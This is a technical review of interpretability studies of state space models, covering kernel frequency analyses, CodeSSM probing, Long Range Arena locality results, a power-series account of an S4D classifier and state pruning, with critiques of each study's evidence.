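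A vulnerability detector reads a function from a program and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. Distant context could matter, since a function may set aside memory in its first lines and misuse it much later. In *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained six small detectors on ReVeal, a dataset of 22,734 functions from Chromium and the Linux Debian kernel, of which 2,240 are vulnerable. They cut each function off at 256 tokens and kept a tenth of the dataset for testing.

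The six detectors differ only in how they extract features from the token vectors. Two use convolutions without S4D, one uses only one S4D layer, and three combine S4D with a convolution. One of these three has a state memory replay (SMR) block, which multiplies the output of a short convolution by the original token vectors, entry by entry, and passes the result to S4D. After extracting features, every detector applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and max pooling, which keeps each feature's largest value across all positions. A final layer makes the prediction.

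When S4D worked alone, its kernel had a dominant frequency of about 0.18, or a period of 5 to 6 tokens. After the SMR block, the dominant frequency was about 0.02, or a period of about 50 tokens. The SMR model also had the best F1 score, 88.03 compared with 87.02 for S4D alone. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that S4D alone cannot capture long-range dependencies in this task, and that the SMR block lets it do so and improves performance. The abstract of a retitled version, *Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, also links the kernel's range to performance.

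Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the six detectors find vulnerable functions. A model that always answers "not vulnerable" would be right about 90.1 per cent of the time, while the most accurate detector was right 88.26 per cent of the time. This does not prove that the detectors failed, because the researchers weighted the training loss to compensate for the rarity of vulnerable functions, which can lower overall accuracy while catching more flaws.

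The F1 scores have a similar problem. In the published results, recall equals accuracy for every model, which happens when recall is averaged across the two classes in proportion to their size. The F1 scores are therefore probably weighted the same way, so they mostly reflect performance on the nine-tenths of functions that are not vulnerable. A model that always answered "not vulnerable" would score 85.5 on that measure.

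The last two columns below show each model's performance on vulnerable functions, calculated from its published accuracy and weighted precision. If the test set has the same class balance as the whole dataset, these two figures determine how many functions the model flagged correctly and incorrectly. The weighted F1 scores implied by these counts match the published ones to within 0.01 for all six models, which supports the calculation.

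| Feature extractor | Dominant period (tokens) | Published F1 | Vulnerable functions found (%) | F1 on the vulnerable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | no S4D | 87.66 | 38 | 37 |
| Depthwise separable convolution | no S4D | 87.57 | 43 | 40 |
| S4D alone | 5–6 | 87.02 | 34 | 34 |
| Convolution, then S4D | 7 | 86.22 | 46 | 38 |
| Depthwise convolution with S4D | 12 | 87.17 | 24 | 29 |
| SMR, then S4D | 50 | 88.03 | 36 | 38 |

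On the vulnerable class, the SMR model does no better than the model with a 7-token period, and slightly worse than a convolution that has no S4D layer and covers only a few tokens at a time. The model with a 12-token period does worst. These results show no clear relation between a slower kernel and better detection.

The differences are also small. The test set has about 2,273 functions, about 224 of them vulnerable, and the SMR model classifies 27 more functions correctly than S4D alone. Ravikumar and colleagues report one value per model and no spread across repeated training runs, so a different random start might change the models' ranking.

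The kernels are hard to compare across the models. An S4D layer normally has a separate kernel for every feature, but the researchers report one dominant frequency per model without explaining how they chose or combined the kernels. The layers also receive different inputs. S4D alone has to detect local patterns itself, whereas in the SMR model a convolution does some of this first. A slower kernel may reflect only this difference, not the context that the task requires.

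### Why frequency is not memory length

The decay rate and frequency of an S4D mode are the real and imaginary parts of its continuous-time eigenvalue. They are separate parameters, so training can change one without the other.

The table shows the consequences for a few simple kernels. The last column gives the number of tokens, counting back from the current one, that hold 95 per cent of the kernel's total absolute weight.

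| Kernel | Response at f = 0 | Response at f = 0.5 | Tokens holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5^t | 2 | 0.67 | 5 |
| (−0.99)^t | 0.5 | 100 | 299 |
| A single weight of 1 at t = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A single weight of 1 at t = 200 | 1 | 1 | 201 |

Whether a kernel is low-pass or high-pass does not determine how long it retains an input. The kernel 0.5^t is low-pass but retains only about a thousandth of an input after ten tokens. The kernel (−0.99)^t is high-pass and has a time constant of about 100 tokens, so it retains 90 per cent after ten.

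The method does worse on the two single-weight kernels, which it cannot tell apart. A weight of 1 at position d gives K̂(f) = e^(−2πifd), which has magnitude 1 at every frequency for any d. A layer that copies the current token therefore has the same entropy, centroid and LHFR as a layer that copies the token 200 positions back, and neither has a dominant frequency. The delay changes only the phase of K̂(f), and these measures do not depend on phase.

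A kernel's frequency spectrum gives some information about its range. A narrow peak requires a long kernel, because it takes many tokens to tell two similar frequencies apart. But the kernels in the ReVeal study had broad spectra. Even the SMR model's kernel had an entropy of 3.79, the lowest of the group. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, that is equivalent to spreading the power evenly over about 44 frequencies.

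In a particular trained model, the modes that oscillate slowly may also happen to decay slowly. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022) introduced DSS, a diagonal relative of S4, and found that modes with faster decay generally had higher frequencies after training, a pattern absent at initialization. In such a model, low-pass kernels would tend to have longer memories. Examining the code models' kernels could show whether they share this pattern.

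The most direct fix is to measure the kernel's weights in the time domain, as in the last column of the table. Ravikumar and colleagues examined their kernels in the time domain, but they measured the largest weights and the largest jumps between neighbouring weights, neither of which shows how far back a kernel extends.

A long kernel may have no effect on the predictions, so the next step is to set all of a trained kernel's weights beyond some distance to zero, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and check whether the predictions change. If the SMR model found just as many vulnerable functions with its kernel cut to ten tokens, the kernel's 50-token period would be irrelevant to detection.

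Wang and colleagues altered the memory itself in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. They fixed one channel of the state transition matrix at zero, which discards the past immediately, and another at one, which keeps it without decay. This helped models retrieve distant tokens in associative recall, a synthetic task in which a model must retrieve an item that appeared earlier paired with a cue. Because the intervention changed the rate of decay, the result is more direct evidence about memory length than a spectrum is.

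### CodeSSM before and after fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) extended kernel analysis to CodeSSM, a 12-layer model they pretrained on ordinary text and code. Three of them had also worked on the ReVeal study. Each layer runs one S4D kernel forwards over the sequence and another backwards, then multiplies their outputs. All 1,024 features in a layer share both kernels, so the whole model has only 24 kernels.

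The researchers wanted to explain why CodeSSM was better than RoCoder, a transformer trained under similar conditions, at finding the Stack Overflow answer that matches a question, but worse at type inference. Type inference means predicting what type of value a variable holds, such as an integer or a string.

The first test used a probing method called DirectProbe to examine what the two models' activations contain. Each data point combines the activations of two tokens and has a label for the relation between them. DirectProbe begins with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the nearest clusters with the same label. It rejects a merger if the region spanned by the new cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label. It classifies new pairs of tokens by their proximity to the finished clusters.

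Two of the tests concern the syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest. One is to predict whether two tokens are siblings, meaning they share a parent in the tree, and the other is to predict how many steps apart they are, from two to six. The third test concerns data flow, or which variables get their values from which others. The table gives each model's best accuracy in any tested layer, in per cent. Because the researchers average accuracy over the labels, giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent on siblings, 20 on distance and 33 on data flow.

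| Model | Siblings | Tree distance | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSSM, pretrained | 85.4 | 63.2 | 82.4 |
| CodeSSM, tuned for answer retrieval | 82.8 | 61.8 | 80.7 |
| CodeSSM, tuned for type inference | 78.8 | 55.0 | 78.0 |
| RoCoder, pretrained | 79.6 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| RoCoder, tuned for answer retrieval | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.6 |
| RoCoder, tuned for type inference | 83.6 | 62.6 | 81.0 |

After pretraining, probes recovered more syntactic information from CodeSSM's activations than from RoCoder's. Fine-tuning on type inference reversed this, as the amount recovered fell for CodeSSM and rose for RoCoder. These results don't show whether the models use that information.

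To explain the loss, Wu and colleagues developed SSM-Interpret, which classifies kernels as low-pass, band-pass or high-pass by their spectral centroid and LHFR. They rejected the dominant frequency, which the ReVeal study used, because a kernel can have a sharp peak in one part of the spectrum and most of its energy elsewhere. A low-pass kernel should have a centroid below about 0.16 and an LHFR far above 10, a high-pass kernel should have a centroid above about 0.33 and an LHFR far below 1, and the rest are band-pass.

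In the pretrained model, layers 8 and 10, which had the most recoverable syntax, each paired a low-pass kernel with a high-pass one. Wu and colleagues suggest that such pairs capture both distant and nearby context. After fine-tuning on type inference, layer 1's forward kernel changed from band-pass to high-pass, and layer 4's from low-pass to band-pass. Layer 1's backward kernel was already high-pass. The researchers argue that the early layers became biased towards nearby tokens, so the model lost distant context.

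This rests on very few kernels. The other 22 stayed in the same categories, although they may have shifted within them. Layer 4's forward kernel also changed from low-pass to band-pass after fine-tuning on answer retrieval, which removed much less syntax. So the only change of category specific to type inference was in layer 1's forward kernel.

The changes in accuracy also contradict the explanation that the kernels moved towards nearby context during fine-tuning. If they had, the model should have kept its information about close syntactic relations and lost information about distant ones. Instead, accuracy fell at every distance, and fell most at the shortest. In layer 6, accuracy on tokens two steps apart in the syntax tree fell from 77 to 66 per cent, while at six steps it fell from 48 to 40 per cent. In layer 10, it fell from 79 to 64 per cent at two steps and from 52 to 43 per cent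 at six. Over the same fine-tuning, RoCoder's accuracy at two steps in layer 6 rose from 65 to 78 per cent.

Wu and colleagues argue that CodeSSM shifted towards short-range patterns but lacked the capacity to learn them with only two kernels per layer. This is possible, but if a shift to high frequencies can accompany either a gain or a loss of short-range information, we cannot use the shift to predict which information the model will lose.

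Part of the difficulty may be that distance in a kernel is the number of tokens along the text, while distance in the probe is the number of steps in the syntax tree. The opening and closing brackets of a long block can be siblings in the tree with a hundred tokens between them, and two adjacent tokens can be far apart in the tree. A test that grouped token pairs by the number of tokens between them would be easier to compare with the kernels.

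The researchers also argue that multiplying two high-pass outputs strengthens the bias towards fast variation, but multiplying pure high-frequency waves does the opposite. For example, the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 multiplied by itself is constant. The product of waves with frequencies f and g contains the frequencies f − g and f + g. At one sample per token, a frequency above 0.5 looks the same as 1 minus that frequency, so if f and g both exceed one third, both components of the product lie below one third. Real outputs mix many frequencies, but a layer with two high-pass kernels can still pass on slow information.

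Another problem is that Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the same models they then classified. They tried several values and kept those that left the fewest outliers. In their plot of the pretrained model, every centroid is below about 0.23, and the stated cutoff for high-pass kernels is 0.33, yet they label four of the model's backward kernels high-pass. Those labels must depend on the LHFR. A fairer test would be to apply fixed thresholds to models that weren't used to choose them, or to report how far each centroid moved.

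The short-range and long-range labels can also misdescribe a kernel's memory, because they are based on frequency. Both thresholds classify (−0.99)^t as high-pass, so it would count as short-range, even though its weights shrink by only 1% in magnitude per token. They classify a smooth hump of weights as low-pass, so it would count as long-range. If the hump is sin²(πt/16) for the first 16 tokens and zero afterwards, though, the layer gives no weight to anything more than 15 tokens back.

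One could test this explanation directly by putting the pretrained forward kernel back into layer 1 of the fine-tuned model. If the shift in that kernel caused the loss of syntactic information, restoring the kernel should bring back some of that information and perhaps some accuracy on type inference. A recovery would be strong evidence for the explanation, but a failure would not rule it out, because the later layers have adapted to the new kernel.

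### Redesigning CodeSSM

Wu and colleagues tested their diagnosis by building new versions of the model. In one, they added a convolution covering three neighbouring tokens alongside the S4D kernels, to supply the short-range processing they thought was missing. They also removed one layer from this version so that it had slightly fewer parameters than the original. In the others, they increased the number of kernels in each direction from 1 to 8 or 1,024. They chose 8 after comparing different numbers in small pretraining runs.

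| Model | Code search | Answer retrieval | Type inference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSSM | 25.39 | 76.08 | 59.70 |
| With added convolution | 29.83 | 78.24 | 60.04 |
| With 8 kernels | 30.89 | 79.57 | 60.98 |
| With 1,024 kernels | 28.19 | 76.01 | 60.38 |

The scores for code search and answer retrieval are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 100 if the correct result comes first, 50 if second and 33 if third, and the reported score is the average over all queries.

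The eight-kernel model did best on every task, so sharing one kernel among all the features probably limited CodeSSM. The results give weaker support to the spectral diagnosis, which concerned type inference. F1 on that task rose by only 1.28 points, while the largest gain was 5.5 points, on code search. Adding a convolution tests more specifically whether the model lacked short-range processing, and it raised type-inference F1 by only 0.34 points. A version that grouped the convolution's channels differently scored 58.76, below the unmodified model. The researchers report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

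The model with the added convolution also makes it less clear that high-pass kernels are harmful. Half of its 22 kernels are high-pass, including both kernels in each of its last two layers, compared with 4 of the original model's 24. Wu and colleagues suggest that the late layers need only nearby tokens because earlier layers have already brought in distant information. Cutting the late layers' kernels to a few tokens could test this explanation.

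### Do long-sequence tasks need long context?

We can expect a model to learn long-range kernels only if its task rewards them. The *Long Range Arena* (2020) benchmark was designed with a focus on long-range dependencies, and its six tasks have inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. On the five tasks with shorter inputs, the original transformer averaged 54 per cent accuracy and S4 averaged 84 per cent. Many researchers took such results as evidence that SSMs use distant context, and *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) still uses the benchmark this way.

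The DSS researchers tested this by limiting every kernel to 128 positions, so that the model could reach further only by stacking layers. They also recorded where each kernel of the full model has its largest weight, and reported the position by which 95 per cent of the kernels had peaked.

| Task | Full kernel (%) | Kernel cut to 128 (%) | 95% of kernels peak within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, as bytes | 84.8 | 75.4 | 124 |
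| Small photographs | 85.7 | 83.8 | 66 |
| Spoken words | 97.7 | 96.7 | 81 |
| Nested arithmetic (synthetic) | 60.6 | 51.6 | 89 |
| Pathfinder (synthetic) | 84.6 | 65.1 | 87 |
| Path-X (synthetic) | 87.8 | failed | 1,269 |

The spoken-word task, which is not part of the benchmark, uses recordings that are 16,000 samples long, but limiting each layer to 128 samples lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. In Pathfinder, the model must decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image, and Path-X is a larger version of this task. Almost all of the Pathfinder kernels peak within 87 positions, yet the shorter kernels lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, so the smaller weights further back must matter. The position of a kernel's peak is therefore another unreliable guide to the context a model uses.

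In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) found that judging sentiment does not require long kernels, although the fall of nine points on film reviews suggests that it does. They trained ordinary convolutional networks with small kernels and compared them with MEGA, the best model on the benchmark at the time. On the reviews, a four-layer network with seven-byte kernels scored 90.61 per cent, compared with 90.43 for MEGA. Each layer reaches three bytes to either side, so after four layers every feature depends on a window of 25 bytes, or about five words.

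The two results differ because each also depends on the model's design and training. When Miralles-González and colleagues trained S4 to fill in masked bytes as well as to classify reviews, its accuracy rose from 86.82 to 91.01 per cent. A drop in accuracy after shortening a kernel therefore shows that a particular model, trained in a particular way, benefited from the longer kernel, but not that the task needs distant context.

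The classifier has to combine evidence from the whole review, but it can find that evidence in short phrases and add it up, much as the GRU trained on Yelp reviews did. An SSM can do this addition by averaging over positions, so its layers may need only a short memory.

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, also improved a transformer's scores on the benchmark by building in a preference for smooth variation and nearby positions. Amos, Berant and Gupta found that ordinary transformers could match S4 if they were first trained to restore corrupted inputs from the task's own data. Miralles-González and colleagues trained a transformer that averaged 85.69 per cent on five tasks without separate pretraining. They also trained a network whose long kernels had no built-in structure, and it averaged 85.98 per cent, compared with 84.19 for S4 under the same training.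 They conclude that the structure of SSM kernels makes learning these tasks more efficient but does not make the models better at using distant context.

Some tasks in the benchmark need more than local context. On nested arithmetic, the best small-kernel network scored 52.93 per cent, compared with 63.14 for MEGA. On Pathfinder, networks with kernels of up to 31 positions stayed near the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A kernel of 61 raised accuracy to 72.28 per cent, compared with 96.01 for MEGA. The benchmark presents each image as a single row of pixels, which puts vertically adjacent pixels 32 positions apart, so following even a continuous line down the image requires long kernels. Both tasks are synthetic, and Miralles-González and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks for future tests of long-range ability because their designers can control how much distance a solution requires.

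## Can a classifier's whole computation be written as one formula?

A kernel describes only the linear part of a state-space classifier. The class scores also depend on the nonlinear function that follows and on the averaging over positions. Shikder and colleagues combine these steps in one formula for a single-layer S4D classifier. They describe the modes as waves travelling round a ring, then expand the nonlinear function, GELU, into terms that contain single waves, products of two waves, and so on.

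The formula is correct, and it shows what information a one-layer classifier of this kind can use. The experiments give weaker support to the claim that a trained model classifies brain signals through interactions between waves.

### Modes as waves on a ring

The wave description comes from research on coupled oscillators. In the Kuramoto model, the standard model of this kind, each oscillator has an angle, and the others pull it by amounts that depend on the sine of the difference between their angles. These equations are nonlinear and usually have no exact solution. Shikder and colleagues use a variant that does have one:

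dψ_m/dt = κ Σ_j a_mj (sin θ_mj − i cos θ_mj), with θ_mj = ψ_j − ψ_m − φ_mj

Here ψ_m is the state of oscillator m, a_mj is the strength of the connection from oscillator j, φ_mj is a delay, and κ scales all the connections. The cosine term, which the Kuramoto model lacks, makes the equations solvable because sin θ − i cos θ equals −i e^(iθ). Substituting x_m = e^(iψ_m) gives

dx_m/dt = Σ_j K_mj x_j, with K_mj = κ a_mj e^(−iφ_mj)

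This equation is linear, so the oscillator network is a linear system in unusual coordinates. This is why it can match the linear part of an SSM exactly.

If N oscillators sit on a ring and each has the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, the eigenvectors of K are waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles around the ring. The connection strengths and delays determine only the eigenvalues. Shikder and colleagues chose strengths and delays that reproduce the eigenvalues of S4D-Lin, which are −1/2 + iπn for mode n. In the resulting network, connections weaken with distance and their delays change steadily with distance.

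The same construction works for any list of eigenvalues, and the researchers also drew rings for two other diagonal SSMs. Nothing in a trained S4D specifies a ring, since other coordinates for the state would give the same outputs. The ring is a way to picture the state, and it is useful if it makes the computation easier to follow.

Shikder and colleagues used S4D-Lin with a step size of 0.01, so each mode shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.005), or 0.995, per step and has a time constant of 200 steps. Mode n also rotates by 0.01πn radians per step, so its period is 200/n steps. For example, mode 4 has a period of 50 steps and mode 8 has a period of 25.

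Mode n has n wavelengths around the ring and takes 200/n steps to move forward one wavelength, so every mode takes 200 steps to go all the way around. Because the modes travel at the same speed and shrink at the same rate, a pattern made from them keeps its shape as it moves.

If an input excites all 64 modes equally, the waves add up to a pulse at one point on the ring. The pulse moves about one node every three steps, and the next input creates another pulse behind it. The ring resembles a circular tape of recent inputs, and each pulse's position shows how long ago its input arrived. After 200 steps, a pulse returns to its starting point at 37 per cent of its original size and overlaps the newest input's pulse.

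This picture holds only if the frequencies are evenly spaced and all the waves decay at the same rate. Shikder and colleagues kept the eigenvalues fixed during training, which preserved both conditions. If training had changed the eigenvalues, the waves could have travelled at different speeds, and the pulses would have spread out.

### From waves to class scores

Let μ_n(k) be the value of mode n at position k. Each of the model's 64 features is the real part of a weighted sum of the modes:

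y_k = Re(Σ_n c_n μ_n(k))

Every feature has its own weights c_n. The class scores are

O = (1/T) W Σ_k GELU(y_k)

where T is the length of the recording, W is the readout matrix, and GELU acts on each feature separately. So far this is only the model written out in full. The next step is to replace GELU with its power series:

GELU(y) = 0.5y + 0.399y² − 0.066y⁴ + 0.010y⁶ − …

Since y is a sum of modes, 0.5y contains each mode on its own and y² contains products of two modes. GELU has no odd-order terms above the first, so the next products contain four modes.

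Shikder and colleagues call this expansion a Carleman embedding, after a method that treats the powers of a nonlinear system's variables as new variables. The method can be elaborate when the nonlinear function affects the next state, but here GELU acts only on the layer's output, so the embedding is the ordinary power series.

Squaring a feature produces two products for each pair of modes. For modes 4 and 8, these are μ_4 μ_8 and μ_4 μ̄_8. The bar denotes the complex conjugate, which rotates in the opposite direction, so the frequencies add in the first product and subtract in the second. The table shows how the modes and their products behave after a single input.

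| Term | Period (steps) | Time constant (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| μ_4 | 50 | 200 |
| μ_8 | 25 | 200 |
| μ_4 μ_8 | 16.7 | 100 |
| μ_4 μ̄_8 | 50 | 100 |
| μ_4 squared | 25 | 100 |
| μ_4 μ̄_4 | does not oscillate | 100 |

The last product is the squared size of mode 4, which researchers call its energy. The products decay twice as fast as the modes because both factors shrink at every step.

In a real recording, new input arrives at every step, and the model averages the result over the whole recording. This averaging removes much of the detail in the wave picture.

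The first-order term mostly measures the recording's mean level, even though it is a sum of waves. This is because the average of a linear filter's output is approximately the average input multiplied by the filter's response to a constant. If mode 4 oscillates steadily for about 900 steps, the oscillation's average is less than 2 per cent of its amplitude.

For the second-order term, recall that each mode is a weighted sum of past inputs. The product of two modes is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, u_(k−s) u_(k−t). Averaging over k leaves only the average product of inputs that are a given number of steps apart. This is the autocorrelation, R_τ, where τ is the gap. For a recording with one channel, the output margin to second order is approximately

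c + g ū + Σ_τ G_τ R_τ

where ū is the mean input and the constants c, g and G_τ depend only on the trained parameters. The approximation ignores the start of the recording, where the state is still building up from zero, and the end. Both matter somewhat when modes last 200 steps and recordings last about 900.

The autocorrelation is the same if the recording is played backwards, so to second order a one-channel classifier cannot distinguish a signal that repeatedly rises slowly and falls suddenly from its reverse. The two signals contain the same frequencies with the same power but differ in the relative phases of those frequencies.

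Shikder and colleagues claim that interactions between waves depend on their relative phase and so provide information beyond the waves' amplitudes. The phase affects the product at any one moment, but the product's average over a one-channel recording depends only on the autocorrelation, which contains the same information as the power at each frequency. With several channels, the average also includes products of inputs from different channels, so the relative timing of the channels can matter.

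### Detecting a rhythm in noise

The first experiment used the synthetic dataset of 15 Hz waves, 20 Hz waves and pure noise. The waves had random amplitudes and phases, and the noise had slightly more power than the waves. Each class had 300 signals of 900 steps each.

A resonant mode can easily pick out such a rhythm. With decay 0.995, a mode tuned exactly to a wave multiplies the wave's amplitude by about 100, but multiplies the typical size of random noise by only 10. So a wave with slightly less power than the noise at the input becomes about 13 times as large as the noise in that mode.

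Shikder and colleagues computed the energy of each mode by summing its squared size over time. Only a few modes differed much between the classes, and mode 101 differed most. Its energy was lowest for the signals with only noise and differed clearly between the two rhythms.

They conclude that the linear recurrence is enough to distinguish these simple inputs. But energy is the square of a mode's size, so the model needs GELU to use it.

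It is also unclear what mode 101 is, since the default model has only 64 modes. The paper gives no sampling rate, but if a step of 0.01 means a hundredth of a second, mode n has a frequency of n/2 Hz. Modes 30 and 40 would then match the two rhythms, while a mode 101 would be at 50.5 Hz. The numbering may list 64 complex conjugates first, which would make number 101 roughly mode 37, at about 18.5 Hz.

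The experiment may show little about what the model learned. Shikder and colleagues trained the readout W and the mixing weights C but kept the eigenvalues fixed. If B was also fixed, as this description implies, training could not change the modes' energies. In that case, an untrained model would show the same separation between the classes, because the separation comes from the data and from frequencies the researchers chose in advance.

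### Waves in brain signals

The second experiment used SelfRegulationSCP1, a dataset of multichannel brain recordings. SCP stands for slow cortical potentials, gradual shifts in the brain's voltage. Shikder and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the dataset and compared the model's output margin with the margins from shortened versions of the formula.

| Terms included | Share of performance explained (%) |
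|---|---|
| First order | 83 |
| First and second order | 94 |
| Complete GELU | 100 |

The researchers also found that modes 4 and 8 grew and shrank at different times during a recording, and that the average of Re(μ_4 μ_8) had different distributions in the two classes. They conclude that the model uses interactions between waves as well as individual waves.

The complete formula scores 100 per cent by definition, because it is the model. The other two percentages are harder to interpret. The text describes them as shares of the model's classification accuracy, but the figure measures them on the output margin, which can give very different results. Changing a margin from 2.0 to 0.5 leaves the answer the same, while the much smaller change from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses it. A version that explains 94 per cent of the margin could therefore match the model's answers every time or fail on most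 of the close cases.

The researchers also removed every test recording that the model had misclassified, to isolate the mechanism behind correct answers. This makes the margins easier to approximate, because all the remaining margins for one class are positive and all those for the other are negative. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with average margins of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. An approximation that gave every recording its class's average margin would then explain 92 per cent of the variance, without reproducing any of the differences between recordings of the same class. If the published percentages are shares of variance, they should be compared with such a baseline.

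Excluding the recordings that the model misclassified also removes useful tests of the explanation, because a good account of the mechanism should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Shikder and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy on the full test set, so we do not know how many recordings they left out.

The 83 per cent for first-order terms may have a simple explanation. These terms mostly measure each channel's mean level, and the dataset concerns slow shifts in voltage, so a classifier given only each channel's mean voltage might perform well. Comparing such a classifier with the model would show whether the first-order result needs to be described in terms of waves.

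The second-order figure comes from a parabola fitted to GELU, not from the y² term of the exact series. Cutting the power series off after y² works well only for small activations. At y = 1 it gives 0.90 instead of GELU's 0.84, but at y = 3 it gives 5.09 instead of 3.00. To avoid this, Shikder and colleagues rescaled the activations, clipped those outside a fixed range, and used Chebyshev polynomials to fit the parabola over that range.

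Fitting a parabola to GELU changes the size of the interaction between modes. For example, an equally weighted fit between −3 and 3 gives y² a coefficient of 0.17, less than half of the 0.399 in the power series. The fitted parabola also includes some of what the series assigns to products of four, six and more modes. The 94 per cent is therefore evidence that a parabola can replace GELU reasonably well in this model, but it does not show that products of two modes account for the 11-point improvement in the exact formula.

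Like a successful probe, the result for modes 4 and 8 does not show that the model uses the information in their product. The formula makes this easy to check. Let w_ℓ be the difference between the two classes' readout weights for feature ℓ, and let c_ℓ4 and c_ℓ8 be the weights of the two modes in that feature. In the exact series, μ_4 μ_8 contributes

0.399 Re(P × average of μ_4 μ_8), with P = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ c_ℓ4 c_ℓ8

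to the output margin. If P is close to zero, the product has almost no effect on the answer, however well it separates the classes. Shikder and colleagues do not report P or the corresponding weight for μ_4 μ̄_8.

They also do not remove individual interactions. Their only ablation truncates the series, which removes every product of a given order at once. One could delete the terms for modes 4 and 8 from the formula, recompute the margins, and count how many answers change. Repeating this for every pair would show whether the answers depend on a few interactions or on the combined effect of thousands of small ones.

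Finally, the model is simpler than the SSMs used in practice, because it has one layer and fixed eigenvalues. Speech results from Gu, Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning the frequencies is important for some tasks. In a model with several layers, the second layer receives the output of the first layer's GELU, so its modes respond to products of earlier modes, and the simple division into single waves and pairs no longer holds.

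### Can the formula predict an answer in advance?

Shikder and colleagues argue that the formula could predict outputs "without necessarily needing even to run the model", whereas they say other interpretability methods observe a trained model on particular inputs. They suggest that their approach could eventually help to control language models.

For a single recording, the complete formula saves no computation, because it contains the value of every mode at every position, and computing those values requires running the recurrence. The power series then replaces one simple function with a long sum.

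Their argument is stronger for predictions about many inputs. The second-order version needs only a recording's mean and autocorrelation. Once we calculate g and G_τ from the trained parameters, we can work out how doubling the strength of a 10 Hz rhythm would change the margin, without following the state through the recording. We can also see which rhythms favour each class by converting G_τ into a function of frequency. These predictions could fail if the terms above second order are too large to ignore.

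Another prediction holds at every order. GELU satisfies

GELU(y) − GELU(−y) = y

If we flip the sign of every input in a recording, every y also changes sign, provided the model adds no constant before the recurrence. The class scores then change by exactly W times the average of y, which depends almost entirely on the recording's mean. A one-layer classifier of this kind therefore gives a zero-mean recording nearly the same scores as its flipped version, so it cannot distinguish upward spikes from downward ones in such recordings.

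This identity also gives a cleaner, exact way to separate the terms, which is to run the model on a recording and on its upside-down version. Half the difference between the two scores is the first-order contribution, and half their sum is the contribution of all the even orders. The method needs no polynomial fit or clipping, and it also works on misclassified recordings.

These predictions meet part of the standard for a good explanation, since they apply to inputs not used to build the formula. Shikder and colleagues did not test such predictions. Even when the formula is exact, the number of pairs is a practical difficulty, because 64 modes form 2,080 pairs, counting each mode's pairing with itself. If only six modes mattered, there would be 21 pairs.

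### How many modes does a classifier need?

Engineers prune trained models to make them faster. They remove modes, which shrinks the state, and check whether accuracy falls. If they don't retrain the model afterwards, pruning is also an ablation experiment that directly tests whether the model needs the removed modes.

Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, gave each mode the score

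‖B_n‖² ‖C_n‖² / (1 − |λ_n|)²

B_n contains the weights from the inputs to the mode, and C_n contains the weights from the mode to the features. The score is the square of the largest amplification the mode could produce for any input. To compare modes across layers, the researchers divided each score by the sum of that score and all the larger ones in its layer. They then removed the modes with the lowest normalized scores.

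Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, replaced the score with the total energy of the mode's response to a single input:

‖B_n‖² ‖C_n‖² / (1 − |λ_n|²)

The peak score favors long memory more strongly than the energy score does. If two modes have the same B and C, but one is multiplied by 0.995 at each step and the other by 0.9, the slower-decaying mode's energy score is 19 times as high and its peak score is about 400 times as high. Padhy and colleagues argue that energy is a better guide because typical inputs rarely produce a mode's largest possible response.

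Both groups tested S4D and S5. S5 is a diagonal SSM in which all the features share one set of modes, as in Shikder and colleagues' formula. The table shows results on real data, with the percentage of states removed in brackets. Each state is one entry of the state vector, and an oscillating mode uses two, a complex value and its conjugate.

| Task and model | Full accuracy (%) | After pruning by peak score | After pruning by energy |
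|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, S4D | 86.40 | 85.95 (80%) | 85.83 (90%) |
| Film reviews, S5 | 88.88 | 88.52 (60%) | 88.24 (80%) |
| Small photographs, S4D | 77.02 | 77.02 (0%) | 76.32 (40%) |
| Small photographs, S5 | 87.30 | 86.34 (30%) | 87.30 (65%) |
| Spoken words, S5 | 96.43 | 96.31 (20%) | 96.40 (45%) |

Removing most of the states from the film-review models had little effect on accuracy, so these models must have relied on a minority of their modes. Results for the photograph models were less consistent. Gwak and colleagues could not remove even a tenth of the states from S4D without losing more than a percentage point of accuracy.

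Padhy and colleagues report that their method removed an average of 60.8 per cent of S5's states across the six tasks of the Long Range Arena and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.29 points. These averages need caution because, in four of the tasks, the pruned model lost between 20 and 80 per cent of its states, yet its published accuracy matches the full model's to two decimal places. On the 10,000 test photographs, one extra error would have changed the second decimal place. New errors and new correct answers could cancel out and produce some ties, but four are surprising, and the researchers do not explain them. The results for film reviews and spoken words do not have this problem.

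In the last layer of an S5 model trained on Path-X, a synthetic line-tracing task, Gwak and colleagues found that pruning tended to remove modes with fast decay or high frequency. This is partly because the pruning score rises steeply as |λ| approaches 1, which favours slowly decaying modes. But accuracy fell only from 98.41 to 97.95 per cent when 30 per cent of the states were removed, which is evidence that the removed modes were unimportant.

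The two scores led to different pruning choices on this task. Gwak and colleagues' method removed many states from the first layer, and they found that a version without the adjustment between layers removed too many from the last two and performed much worse. Padhy and colleagues' method removed states from the later layers and could remove some of those layers completely, apparently without loss of performance. If both results are correct, several different sets of modes are sufficient for the task, so the fact that one method keeps a mode would not prove that the mode is necessary.

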